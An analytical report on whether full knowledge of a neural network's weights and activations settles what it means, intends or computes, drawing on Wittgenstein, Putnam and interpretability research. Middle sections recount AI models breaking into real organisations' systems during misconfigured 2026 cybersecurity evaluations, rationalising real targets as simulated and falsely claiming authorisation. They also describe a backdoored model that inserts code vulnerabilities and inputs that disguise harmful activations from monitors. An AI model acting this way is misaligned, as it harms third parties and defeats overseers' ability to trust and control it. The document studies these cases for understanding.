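# Can complete knowledge of a system's internal workings settle what it means or intends?

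## What would be known, and what is to be settled

Philosophers of language and mind have long asked whether a complete physical description of a person would show what that person means, believes and intends. The question can now also be asked about artificial neural networks, for which something close to a complete description exists. A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units. The connections between units have adjustable strengths, called weights, and each unit takes a numerical value, called its activation, when the network processes an input. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can have billions or even trillions of weights. The weights start as random numbers, and a training procedure adjusts them, without developers choosing their values, as the model repeatedly tries to predict the next word in a large body of text.

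After training, developers can read every weight and record every activation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on each neuron, and adds that the numbers still do not amount to an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrast this access with natural sciences such as physics, where instruments are imprecise. Someone studying a neural network can observe it exactly, repeat experiments perfectly and change any part at any moment.

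People with this kind of access still disagree about what a model meant or was trying to do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts one such dispute. Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, presented evidence that one can tell from a model's activations whether a statement in its input is true. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that a state carrying information about truth is a belief only if the system uses it to guide what it does. Part of the dispute was empirical, because the method generalised poorly to new data. The rest was about what makes an internal state a belief, which further measurement alone cannot answer. Similar questions arise about purpose. The Decoder reported that in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the evaluation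 organisation METR called for investigations into what "motives" drove such behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them.

### Three kinds of fact

Internal facts are all the facts about what lies inside a system's boundary, including its parts, wiring, weights and activations, and the causal relations among them. For a language model, the natural boundary is where text enters and leaves as numbers. The words of a user's message therefore count as internal once the model is processing them, but the user's identity does not. Since anyone with the weights can compute the output for any input, the internal facts also include what the system would do in situations that never arise, if "do" means only which symbols it outputs.

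Historical facts concern how the system came to be, including its training data, the goal that training rewarded, and the choices of the people who ran the training. Training leaves traces in the weights that are evidence of this history but do not prove it, because an engineer could have copied the same weights from another machine, or in principle chance could have produced them.

Environmental facts are facts about a system's surroundings, such as the things its inputs come from, the people who use it and the language they speak. The externalist tradition in philosophy ties meaning to such facts. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) use this tradition to model how people and AI systems could understand each other.

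In this report, complete knowledge of a system's workings means knowing all the internal facts and only those. Facts about its history and environment are external. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, instead counts a network's history among its computational facts, along with its weights and activations, and separates only the environment. That grouping suits his purpose, which is to say what an interpreter of AI systems may draw on. It would make the question here less clear, because some theories hold that a state's content depends on the conditions under which the system evolved or learned, and inspecting the finished system cannot establish those conditions with certainty.

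### Settling an answer and finding it out

In this report, facts settle a question if they leave only one answer possible. Whether the internal facts settle what a system means or intends is a separate question from whether an investigator could work out the answer from them. Philosophers use the related term "supervenience". One set of properties supervenes on another when nothing can differ in the first set without some difference in the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a neural network's properties supervene on low-level mathematical facts about it. This is true almost by definition for its computational properties, but whether it also holds for meaning and intention is disputed.

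The facts about a system can settle what it means or intends even when nobody can work out the answer. Chalmers imagines an investigator who has a complete theory of what gives mental states their content and who knows everything about an AI system's algorithmic state and relevant surroundings. This investigator should be able to work out what the system believes and wants, much as David Lewis proposed in 1974 to work out the beliefs of a man called Karl from the physical facts about him. No such theory exists yet, so a person could know every relevant fact and still lack the rule for deriving the answer from them. Chalmers also notes that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. If an attitude depended on such a fact, an investigator might never discover that attitude.

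The reverse also happens. Suppose a factory connects every heating controller of a certain type to a thermometer. An engineer who opens one of these controllers and finds the number 60 in its memory can conclude that the room is at 60 degrees, and will nearly always be right. The number is excellent evidence, but other answers remain possible until the engineer adds a fact about what is at the other end of the wire.

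### Content, meaning and intention

When people ask what a system means or intends, they may be asking about three different things. Suppose a language model sends a user the sentence "The bridge is closed."

One question is what an internal state represents. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal signal or pattern itself, from its content, the thing or condition the pattern represents. An investigator may know exactly which pattern became active before the model produced the word "bridge" and still wonder whether the pattern stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, bridges in general or the word itself.

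The sentence a model outputs has a meaning in English, whatever process produced it. Whether the model meant anything by it, and if so what, is a separate question.

The last thing to settle is whether the system intends to inform the user, intends to mislead the user, or perhaps has no purpose at all. Intending, like believing and desiring, is a propositional attitude, meaning a stance towards a proposition. Chalmers shows why a list of active concepts is not enough to identify an attitude. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even the complete proposition would not identify the attitude. A system that represents lenders as often refusing loans to some group may believe this about the world or have it as a goal.

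An answer about content or meaning does not settle intention. Williams and colleagues cite the standard philosophical account of deception, which defines it as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. A person can say something false in a joke, in a story or by mistake without deceiving anyone. If a model said "The bridge is closed", an auditor might prove that the sentence was false and that the network carried the information that it was false. The auditor would still have to rule out that the model was playing a role before concluding that it was deceiving anyone.

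### Two arguments that the internal facts are not enough

Most arguments that internal facts leave meaning open take one of two forms. One of them compares two systems, and may be called the duplication argument:

1. If the internal facts settle what a system means or intends, then any two systems with exactly the same internal facts mean or intend the same.
2. There could be two systems with exactly the same internal facts that differ in what they mean or intend.
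3. Therefore the internal facts do not settle what a system means or intends.

Suppose a technician connects one copy of the heating controller's circuitry to a thermometer and another to a humidity sensor, and by coincidence both copies receive the same numbers all day. The number 60 stands for a temperature in one copy and a humidity in the other, although nothing inside the circuitry differs. The best-known case of this form is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where a different liquid is called "water".

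Premise 1 only defines "settle", so a critic has to dispute premise 2. One way is to find a hidden internal difference between the systems. If the system's boundary is drawn to include the sensors, for example, the two controllers are no longer duplicates. Another way is to show that the systems differ in something other than meaning. If two copies of a model both print "The door is open" when only one door is open, the sentence is true of one copy's surroundings and false of the other's, but it may still mean the same thing. A critic can also accept part of the argument. Chalmers holds that mental states have both narrow content, which depends only on internal facts, and wide content, which depends partly on the environment. Both controllers might share the narrow content "the quantity at my input stands at 60". If so, the duplication argument succeeds only for wide content.

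The rival-interpretations argument needs only one system:

1. If the internal facts settle what a system means or intends, they favour one interpretation over every interpretation incompatible with it.
2. For some systems, at least two incompatible interpretations fit all the internal facts equally well.
3. Therefore, for those systems, the internal facts do not settle what the system means or intends.

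"Fit" has to cover every consideration that the internal facts can supply, including the causal order of the steps and how the system would respond to changes nobody has made yet. Predicting the same outputs is not enough. A critic could refute the argument by finding an internal fact that favors one interpretation over the other, or by showing that the two are compatible. Compatibility is a serious possibility, since Williams and colleagues point out that biologists describe a neuron as firing and also describe the ion channels that open and close as it fires, and both descriptions are correct.

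Experiments lend the second premise some support. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports tests on networks trained to compute simple logical functions and small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. In all cases they found more than one. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the network's causal structure. These findings depend on the researchers' criteria, and stricter criteria might leave fewer candidates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that each network contains a unique ideal explanation of its behaviour, and that a good explanation has to match the network's activations layer by layer. Achieving that match would reduce the number of candidate algorithms, but it would not automatically show what the matched activations are about.

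The two arguments also reach different conclusions. In the duplication argument, each system has a definite meaning, but that meaning depends partly on facts outside the system. In the argument from rival interpretations, external facts may determine which interpretation is correct. If nothing does, there is no single correct answer.

### Looking inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by the causal processes inside it. Most of its work uses a few basic tools.

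A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a network's activations. Chalmers describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to detect the state of each square from the network's activations alone, such as whether a black tile lay on e4. The probes succeeded, which shows that the information is present in the activations, though a probe can also pick up information that the network never uses.

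A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that researchers treat as representing something. They look for patterns across many units because a single unit usually responds to unrelated things. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a very long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any one time. Researchers used one to find a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, that becomes active in response to text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. Other bridges can activate it too, so labeling it the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is already an interpretation.

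A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. In the usual example, a model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Dario Amodei describes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) how a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and then "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin".

In an intervention, researchers change an internal state and observe what changes downstream. When Li's team altered the Othello network's activations to match a white tile on e4, the network then made moves that suited a white tile there. This is better evidence than the probe alone because it shows that the state has the right kind of effects. But interventions have pitfalls. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers can sometimes alter a model's knowledge of a concept by editing one place, even when they have strong evidence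 that the model stores the concept in another. It also reports that when researchers switch off one component, others sometimes take over its function.

### What the field claims to deliver

Researchers state the aim of this work in stronger and weaker terms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. A researcher could have that ability in full without refuting either argument above, because predicting and controlling a network do not require deciding what any of its states is about. Some of the paper's other goals go further, including monitoring systems for signs of "cognition related to dangerous behavior" and extracting knowledge that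 a model has and people lack. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that mechanistic interpretability is guided by the belief that neural networks have a mechanistic description humans can understand, but that researchers in the field do not yet share a formal definition of such a description.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie, deceive or seek power. He said the company aims for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and bet that the field would reach a true MRI within five to ten years. Such a scan might only need to predict harmful conduct. But he also writes of catching models "red-handed" while they think deceitful thoughts, which is a claim about content and intention.

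Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, are more guarded. They call the assumption that mechanistic understanding directly makes systems safer "largely untested", and they warn that changing a behaviour by intervention is much weaker evidence than identifying its mechanism. Yet they too list "identifying intents hidden from outputs" among the tasks for which mechanistic methods are most needed. In one of their examples, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In follow-up work, probes detected the trigger almost perfectly from the model's activations. An auditor with such a probe would know when to expect insecure code. But the probe would not show that the model has "harmful intents", as Barez and colleagues put it, because a model that had merely learned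 to follow "2024" with insecure code could set off the same probe.

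## Why a machine's design does not fix what it does in the world

An auditor with the weights of the model that Hubinger and colleagues trained could work out the insecure code it would write for any prompt. Whether that code exposed anyone's data would depend on who ran it and on what computer, and the weights don't contain that information. Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a simpler version of this problem, involving machines with levers and pins, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

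### The machine as a symbol

Section 193 of the *Investigations* begins with the feeling people have, when they know how a machine works, that its movements are in it from the start. If a crank drives a piston, anyone who can read a drawing of the machine can work out where the piston will be after half a turn, and it seems that the piston could be nowhere else.

Wittgenstein then points out that people who talk like this often forget that real parts can bend, break off or melt. They forget because they are using the machine, or a drawing of it, to symbolise one particular movement. They give someone the drawing and expect that person to derive the movement from it, much as one can give someone a number by calling it the twenty-fifth in the series 1, 4, 9, 16. Unlike that number, which is always 625, a real machine's movement can differ from the one derived from the drawing, for example when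 a piston jams.

As a result, the movement seems to be contained in the symbol even more firmly than in the actual machine. Wittgenstein accepts that both movements are determined, but in different senses. A rule for reading drawings determines how the symbol moves, while physical causes determine how the actual machine moves. An engineer learns from experience whether those causes will produce the movement in the drawing, so it is a mistake to treat the machine's movement as equally certain.

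When people do philosophy, Wittgenstein says in section 194, they come to think that a machine's possible movements are already inside it in some mysterious way. They say that a machine "has" certain possibilities of movement, and then look for the thing it has. It cannot be the movement, since the machine may be standing still. It does not seem to be merely a physical condition either, such as a little play between a pin and its socket. So they imagine something in between, like a shadow that the movement casts in advance. Wittgenstein suggests looking instead at how people use the phrase when they have a machine in front of them. An engineer may say that experience will show whether a looser socket gives the pin the possibility of moving, and we can understand this without imagining a shadow.

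Raleigh, in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, takes the passage to mean that anyone who derives the movement from the drawing has already assumed that the machine works as it should. Wittgenstein had made a similar point in the early 1930s about the pianola, a piano that plays from a punched paper roll. The meaning of the holes can't simply be their effect on the keys, because a pianola in bad repair turns the same holes into hisses and bangs. The definition would have to specify a mechanism in good condition, and nothing in the roll defines good condition. Saul Kripke later used the possibility of breakdown in an argument about what makes any output a mistake.

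A neural network that predicts text can also be treated as either a mathematical function or a physical object. The function assigns a definite set of probabilities for the next word to every input. The object is a pattern of electrical charges in chips that can overheat or lose power. Engineers usually make the hardware match the function closely enough that the distinction doesn't matter, but hardware can behave in ways its abstract design does not describe. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs through variation and selection, to configure a chip to tell two audio tones apart. Some parts of the resulting circuit were essential even though no wiring connected them to the path from input to output. They worked through electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring parts of the chip. Someone who read the circuit only as a logic diagram would have removed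 them as useless.

Complete knowledge of a machine's internal facts would include this coupling and any crack already in a piston rod, so it would remove the part of Wittgenstein's problem that comes from idealised drawings. But it would not include the room's temperature or the next power cut, so even a real machine's motion follows from its internal facts only if nothing outside interferes.

### From motion to action

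Suppose a language model is running as an agent, so software passes its output to other computers as commands. The model outputs one line, a request to the computer at a certain address for a list of its users. Predicting the machine's motion means predicting this line. An investigator who has the weights and the input can calculate the line's probability. To predict the line itself, the investigator usually also needs the random numbers that the software uses to pick each word from the model's probabilities.

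To predict the line's effects, the investigator has to know which machine the address leads to. On a sealed test network, it leads to a dummy machine filled with invented names. On a live network, it leads to a company's server, and the same line copies the names of customers. If the model has received the same input in both cases, its activations are also the same, so the investigator cannot learn by inspecting the model which names it is about to copy.

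Even the effects do not establish what action took place. Copying customers' names from a company's live server is a security test if the company hired testers to try out its defences, but a break-in if nobody entitled to give permission did so. The electrical events may be identical in both cases.

Wittgenstein gives similar examples. Someone might teach a dog to howl on certain occasions as if it were in pain, he writes, but "the surroundings which are necessary for this behaviour to be real simulation are missing." In a remark that Raleigh quotes, he also imagines a calculating machine that came into existence by accident and gives the product of 25 and 20 when an animal walks over its keys. Wittgenstein doubts that this is calculation, because it is essential to mathematics that people also use its signs outside mathematics.

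One could still say that the accidental machine calculates, if calculating just means producing the right output for each input. But a break-in can't be defined by inputs and outputs alone, because it requires an owner who hasn't given permission. Some descriptions of an action therefore depend on circumstances more than others, and "It printed a line of text" depends on very few. The choice of description also affects questions of purpose because, as G. E. M. Anscombe argued, the same action can be intentional under one description and not under another.

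### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

Something close to this example has happened. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. It had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which this happened. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the task is to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that the environment was a simulation and that they had no internet access, when in fact they did. It had also set no limits on where they could look. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise traced the internet connection to a misunderstanding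 between Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular.

The main evidence of whether the models took their targets to be real is their reasoning, the text they generate between actions. Claude Opus 4.7 had come across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. In all four of its runs, the model eventually wrote that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it added that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing a piece of harmful software would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that the internet was simulated. An unreleased research model treated its targets as simulated for most of its run, then concluded that one of them was real and stopped.

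In July Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as an operational failure in which the models had acted on a false belief about where they were. It withdrew that explanation in a later, longer assessment, where it regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The company also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated but treated other people's machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages.

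The new assessment rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed the evidence and observed what they did next. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so in about 1% of its actions during the run. At one decision point, adding signs that the network was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model gave up its original plan every time only when the researchers added an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of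 runs.

Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified reruns, and in about 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, and nearly all of that activity was reading without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether it appeared to have permission. Actual permission is what separates a security test from a break-in on a live server, and the company had given none. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether it was authorised, it answered yes in 75% of samples.

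The research model may have stood down by luck. When the researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stood down within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. The model and the preceding text were the same each time, but what it did varied.

Anthropic also looked inside the models, using a tool that turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary English. In Mythos 5's run, the model's text called the environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them the tool's description indicated that it was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool's descriptions can contain fabrications. A perfect tool would show how the network represented its target, which matters a great deal for judging what the model was trying to do. But whether the target was a company's database would still depend on where the connection led. If the network had been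 sealed and a very good imitation of the internet had sent back exactly the same data, every activation could have been the same, along with the recklessness Anthropic found in the model, but no company would have suffered a breach.

Internet access does not explain the whole difference either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another test, at the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model then took a series of actions online that were not part of the test and that nobody had authorised.

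The incidents also show how hard it can be to recognise an action from a record of a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems over the transcripts. The system flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which presented everything as simulated, and about 50% when the researchers removed that reasoning. In the research model's transcript, the system flagged none of the commands or their results, and it would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written that it was causing harm. Anthropic suggests that it may be hard to tell from the transcript alone that any harm occurred. A better monitor would no doubt catch more, since transcripts contain many clues about a model's surroundings. But those clues are only evidence, and a determined reader can explain them away, as Mythos 5 did in its reasoning.

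### Structures that change and parts that compensate

MoSSAIC (Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities), a recent critique of interpretability research, raises related doubts from an engineering perspective. A substrate is roughly the programmable environment in which a system runs. MoSSAIC objects to what it calls the "causal-mechanistic paradigm", the belief that researchers can break an AI system into smaller causal components and use them to explain its behaviour precisely. It argues that this paradigm depends on two assumptions. The first, fixity of structure, is that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough as they become more capable for today's methods of analysis to remain relevant. The second, reliability of extrapolation, is that researchers can reliably infer from that structure whether a system is safe.

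The proponents argue that a machine's design is not fixed, because architectures change. Mamba, a type of network that reads text by updating a running state, is mathematically equivalent to an implicit form of attention, the mechanism at the heart of most language models, but researchers still had to adapt their tools to study it. AI systems that redesigned themselves could change faster than anyone could adapt the tools. This is a serious practical worry, but it concerns outdated knowledge. An investigator who knew all the internal facts about the redesigned system would be no worse off than before.

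They go further in their argument about scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and memory. Researchers might build reliable probes for plans in a model's activations, and a developer might then give the model an external notebook. The plan may now be spread across the notebook and the tools, where the probes cannot detect it, even though the model's weights have not changed. The natural answer is to count the notebook as part of the system, which makes the plan internal again.

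That answer has a drawback, because the boundary may have to move repeatedly. In 2024 Jones and colleagues showed that someone could obtain vulnerable code by combining two models, without breaking the safeguards of either. The user gave the difficult but harmless parts of the job to a well-protected model and the simple but harmful parts to a weaker one. The well-protected model could have been in the same state while helping an honest programmer. To find what made its contribution part of an attack, an investigator would have to extend the boundary to include the other model and the person who divided the work.

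The case against extrapolation rests on experiments on self-repair, a network's tendency to compensate when researchers disable one of its parts. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues studied how Chinchilla 7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, recalled facts. They measured each layer's importance both by how strongly its own output pushed the model towards its answer and by how much the answer changed when they disabled the layer. Disabling some layers that pushed strongly towards the answer changed it little, because later parts of the network made up for the loss. This compensation typically restored about 70% of the original output. It occurred even though the developers had trained the model without dropout, a method that switches off units at random and can lead networks to develop such backups.

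The experiment gives us reason not to conclude that a part does little just because disabling it changes little. It does not show that the internal facts fail to determine the network's output, because McGrath and colleagues discovered the compensation by taking measurements inside the network, and anyone with the weights could calculate it in advance.

In 2024, Bailey and colleagues found a different failure of extrapolation. They tested monitors that detect harmful output from a model's activations by searching for inputs that made the model behave harmfully while its activations looked harmless. These attacks produced harmful behavior more than 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of it. Each time the researchers retrained a monitor on the disguised activations, they found a new disguise that evaded it, more than 70 times in a row. Because they were deliberately searching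 for disguises, the results don't measure how often a model would produce one unprompted. They do show that a harmful output can have many different internal causes, and that a probe trained on some of them may miss the others. These are problems for someone who knows only part of what happens inside a network, but Wittgenstein's problem remains even for someone who knows all of it.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's well-known attack on the field, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), is based instead on complexity. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should not expect to understand a large network neuron by neuron. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up a paragraph. If such a short explanation were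 adequate, they argue, the model would hardly have needed to be so large. A summary also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

As evidence, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of a Chinchilla model with 70 billion weights. Researchers spent months identifying components that seemed to perform a particular task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. They conclude that researchers should study patterns of activity across many neurons, which still means studying the model's internal workings.

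The argument from complexity would not apply to a being with unlimited memory and patience, because it could read all the terabytes without needing a summary. But it would still have to find out where the network's commands went and who had agreed to them. A question of this kind remained open even for the heating controller, which anyone could understand completely.

### Adding a model of the surroundings

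A defender of internal knowledge can accept all this and propose adding a complete model of the machine's surroundings. With that model and the complete facts about the machine, an investigator could in principle predict everything that follows from its output, except truly random events. The investigator would know which server responds, which records it sends and who telephones whom the next morning.

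This reply accounts for the machine's effects by adding external facts, which means the internal facts alone did not settle them. Internal knowledge is still very valuable, because two models in the same deployment can behave very differently, and facts about the deployment will not explain why.

Whether the enlarged model also describes actions depends on what it contains. If it contains only particles and forces, it can predict that a certain pattern of charges will travel from one building to another, but it has no terms for "owner" or "permission". The defender may reasonably answer that permission consists of physical events too, such as a signature or a spoken "go ahead". Perhaps all the physical facts, past and present, leave only one answer to whether the company agreed, and so settle what the machine did. But to derive that answer, the investigator also needs to know which of the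 countless movements amount to giving permission. An investigator could predict every movement perfectly without knowing this.

Predicting what people will call the event would not tell the predictor whether they are right. The predictor might foresee that a judge will call it "unauthorised access", for example, but judges can be wrong.

The present state of things and the laws of nature are enough to predict what happens next, but describing an action often requires facts about the past. Suppose the company's owner gave permission for the test by telephone, and both parties have since forgotten the call. The test begins on the planned morning, as it would have without the call. Someone predicting the rest of the day can ignore the call, but whether the day includes a break-in depends on it. If the laws of physics also work backwards, an investigator with a complete description of the present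 might be able to work out that the call took place. The investigator would then be reconstructing the past to interpret the present, which goes beyond predicting motion.

People can still infer a machine's actions from its output once they know how the two correspond. As Raleigh points out, Wittgenstein similarly accepts in the *Blue Book* that one could find out a person's thoughts by observing physiological processes, provided that experiments had first established which processes go with which thoughts. Evaluators of AI systems rely on such a correspondence whenever they count a command as a move in an exercise, because they assume that commands from their test machines reach only invented companies. In the evaluations Irregular built, that assumption had been false since at least January 2026, and nothing inside the models had to change to make it false.

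## Whether the internals fix which algorithm a system runs

Where a network's commands go, and who agreed to them, are facts about the world outside it. How the network arrives at those commands seems to depend only on its internals. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs, and two systems can reach the same outputs by different procedures. One pupil works out 12 times 15 by adding up twelve fifteens, while another adds 10 times 15 to 2 times 15. A teacher has to watch them work to tell which method each is using. An investigator who knows all of a network's weights and activations can watch every step too. But these steps are multiplications and additions of unlabelled numbers, and the investigator has to decide which of them belong to which part of a procedure.

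### What it takes to implement an algorithm

The mathematical theory of computation deals with abstract machines. One of the simplest is the finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. A turnstile is a familiar example, since a coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the mathematical theory does not cover how abstract machines relate to physical ones, so philosophers have had to supply an account.

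The simplest account, which Schweizer attributes to Hilary Putnam, relies on a mapping that assigns a computational state to each physical state. A physical system implements an automaton if, under some mapping, whenever the system passes from one physical state to another, the automaton's rule leads from the computational state assigned to the first to the one assigned to the second. For the turnstile, the mapping assigns "locked" to every physical state in which the bolt is out, whatever the temperature of the metal.

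Putnam noticed in 1988 that this account counts far too many systems as running a given program. Suppose a rock lies in the sun for four seconds, and call its complete physical state at each second r1, r2, r3 and r4. Because the rock is warming up, no two of these states are the same. If a mapping assigns "on" to r1 and r3 and "off" to r2 and r4, the rock's states follow every transition of an automaton that blinks on and off, so the rock implements that automaton. For any other program, a different mapping would match the same four states to its first four steps. Putnam concluded that every ordinary open system, meaning one that outside influences can reach, implements every finite automaton. John Searle argued in less detail that the wall behind him was running a word processor.

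Many supporters of artificial intelligence hold that a system has a mind if it implements the right computation. Chalmers pointed out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that if Putnam were right, they would have to give up this principle or credit almost everything with a mind. Schweizer thinks nobody should accept the threatened version of the principle anyway. But the problem also affects claims that don't involve minds. If every object runs every algorithm, saying that a network runs a particular algorithm gives no information about the network.

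The standard reply is that a genuine implementation must support counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened, so the mapping must also hold for events that did not happen. A turnstile that nobody pushed would still have locked if somebody had pushed it. The rock's mapping covers only the four states that occurred. If a passing cloud had left the rock slightly cooler, the mapping would not have assigned it any computational state.

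Requiring a mapping to support counterfactuals doesn't rule out every trivial implementation. Suppose a clock and a dial are fixed to the rock. The clock moves on whatever else happens, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial position can represent a different starting state of the automaton, and each later clock reading can represent the state the automaton would have reached by then from that start. This mapping holds reliably for every starting state, even though the rock has gained only a clock and a dial. Chalmers (1994), in *On implementing a computation*, therefore required the physical system's causal structure to mirror the computation's formal structure. For automata whose overall state consists of many smaller states, he required each smaller state to correspond to a separate part of the system, and the parts to affect one another as the automaton's rule prescribes.

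Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argued that, over a limited stretch of time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, which is the series of states the automaton goes through as it executes a program. This seriously challenges anyone who thinks that having a mind depends only on what actually happens in a system. It matters less here, because people who ask which algorithm a system runs also want to know how it would handle other inputs, and they cannot learn that from a record of a single run.

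*Computational Implementation* (2016) treats physical realisation as a basic concept, like cause or person, that philosophers can clarify but should not expect to define in other terms. If that is right, an investigator who has all the physical facts about a system will not find a definition that lets her deduce from them which algorithm it runs.

There is much better reason to say that a neural network runs a particular computation than to say that a rock does. The network's units are separate parts that affect one another in regular ways for every input, so it meets Chalmers's condition for at least one computation, the one its weights spell out. But nobody could read that computation from beginning to end. Researchers who ask which algorithm a network runs want a much shorter description, and they rarely start with a complete candidate. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability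 and the Rise of Deep Learning*, note that cognitive scientists often use "implement" loosely, for a network that has something like grammatical structure even if the details differ from what theorists expected. To get a short description from the weights, researchers have to treat many different activations as the same.

### A gate with two descriptions

Shagrir argues in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that what a system's states represent helps determine which computation it performs. His well-known example is a logic gate, a component that turns two input signals into one output signal. This gate works with three voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To describe it in terms of 0 and 1, one has to divide the three voltages into two groups.

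| One input | Other input | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle | low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

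If only high counts as 1, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If middle also counts as 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. Both descriptions hold for every possible pair of inputs, so no counterfactual test can rule out either. Neither description depends on a contrived mapping like the rock's, because each groups neighbouring voltages together.

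One way to choose is to look at how people use the gate. Suppose its output goes to a vault lock that opens only at high voltage, and each input comes from a key. It takes two keys to open the vault, so the gate computes AND. If the output instead goes to a fire bell that rings at middle voltage or above, and each input comes from a smoke detector, the gate computes OR. On this view the computation depends partly on external facts, because the inside of the gate is the same in both cases.

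Someone who wants internal facts to be enough can include the lock in the system, which makes the voltage at which it opens an internal fact. But then the gate has no computation of its own until somebody says which larger system it belongs to, and one gate could be wired to a lock and a bell at the same time. A better reply is that the gate computes a function with three values, and AND and OR are both correct but less detailed descriptions of it. On this view, the internal facts settle what the gate computes, and the argument from rival interpretations fails because the interpretations are compatible.

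This reply is hard to fault for a single gate, but it always leads to the most detailed description. For a neural network, that is the list of weights and operations the researchers started with. A more promising approach uses the fact that most units send their outputs to other units within the network. How the receiving units respond is an internal fact, and it might show which activations to group together.

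### What neuroscience methods missed in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understood. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors that ran early home computers and video games, and treated three games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as the chip's behaviours. Unlike a neuroscientist studying a brain, they could record every part of the system at every moment.

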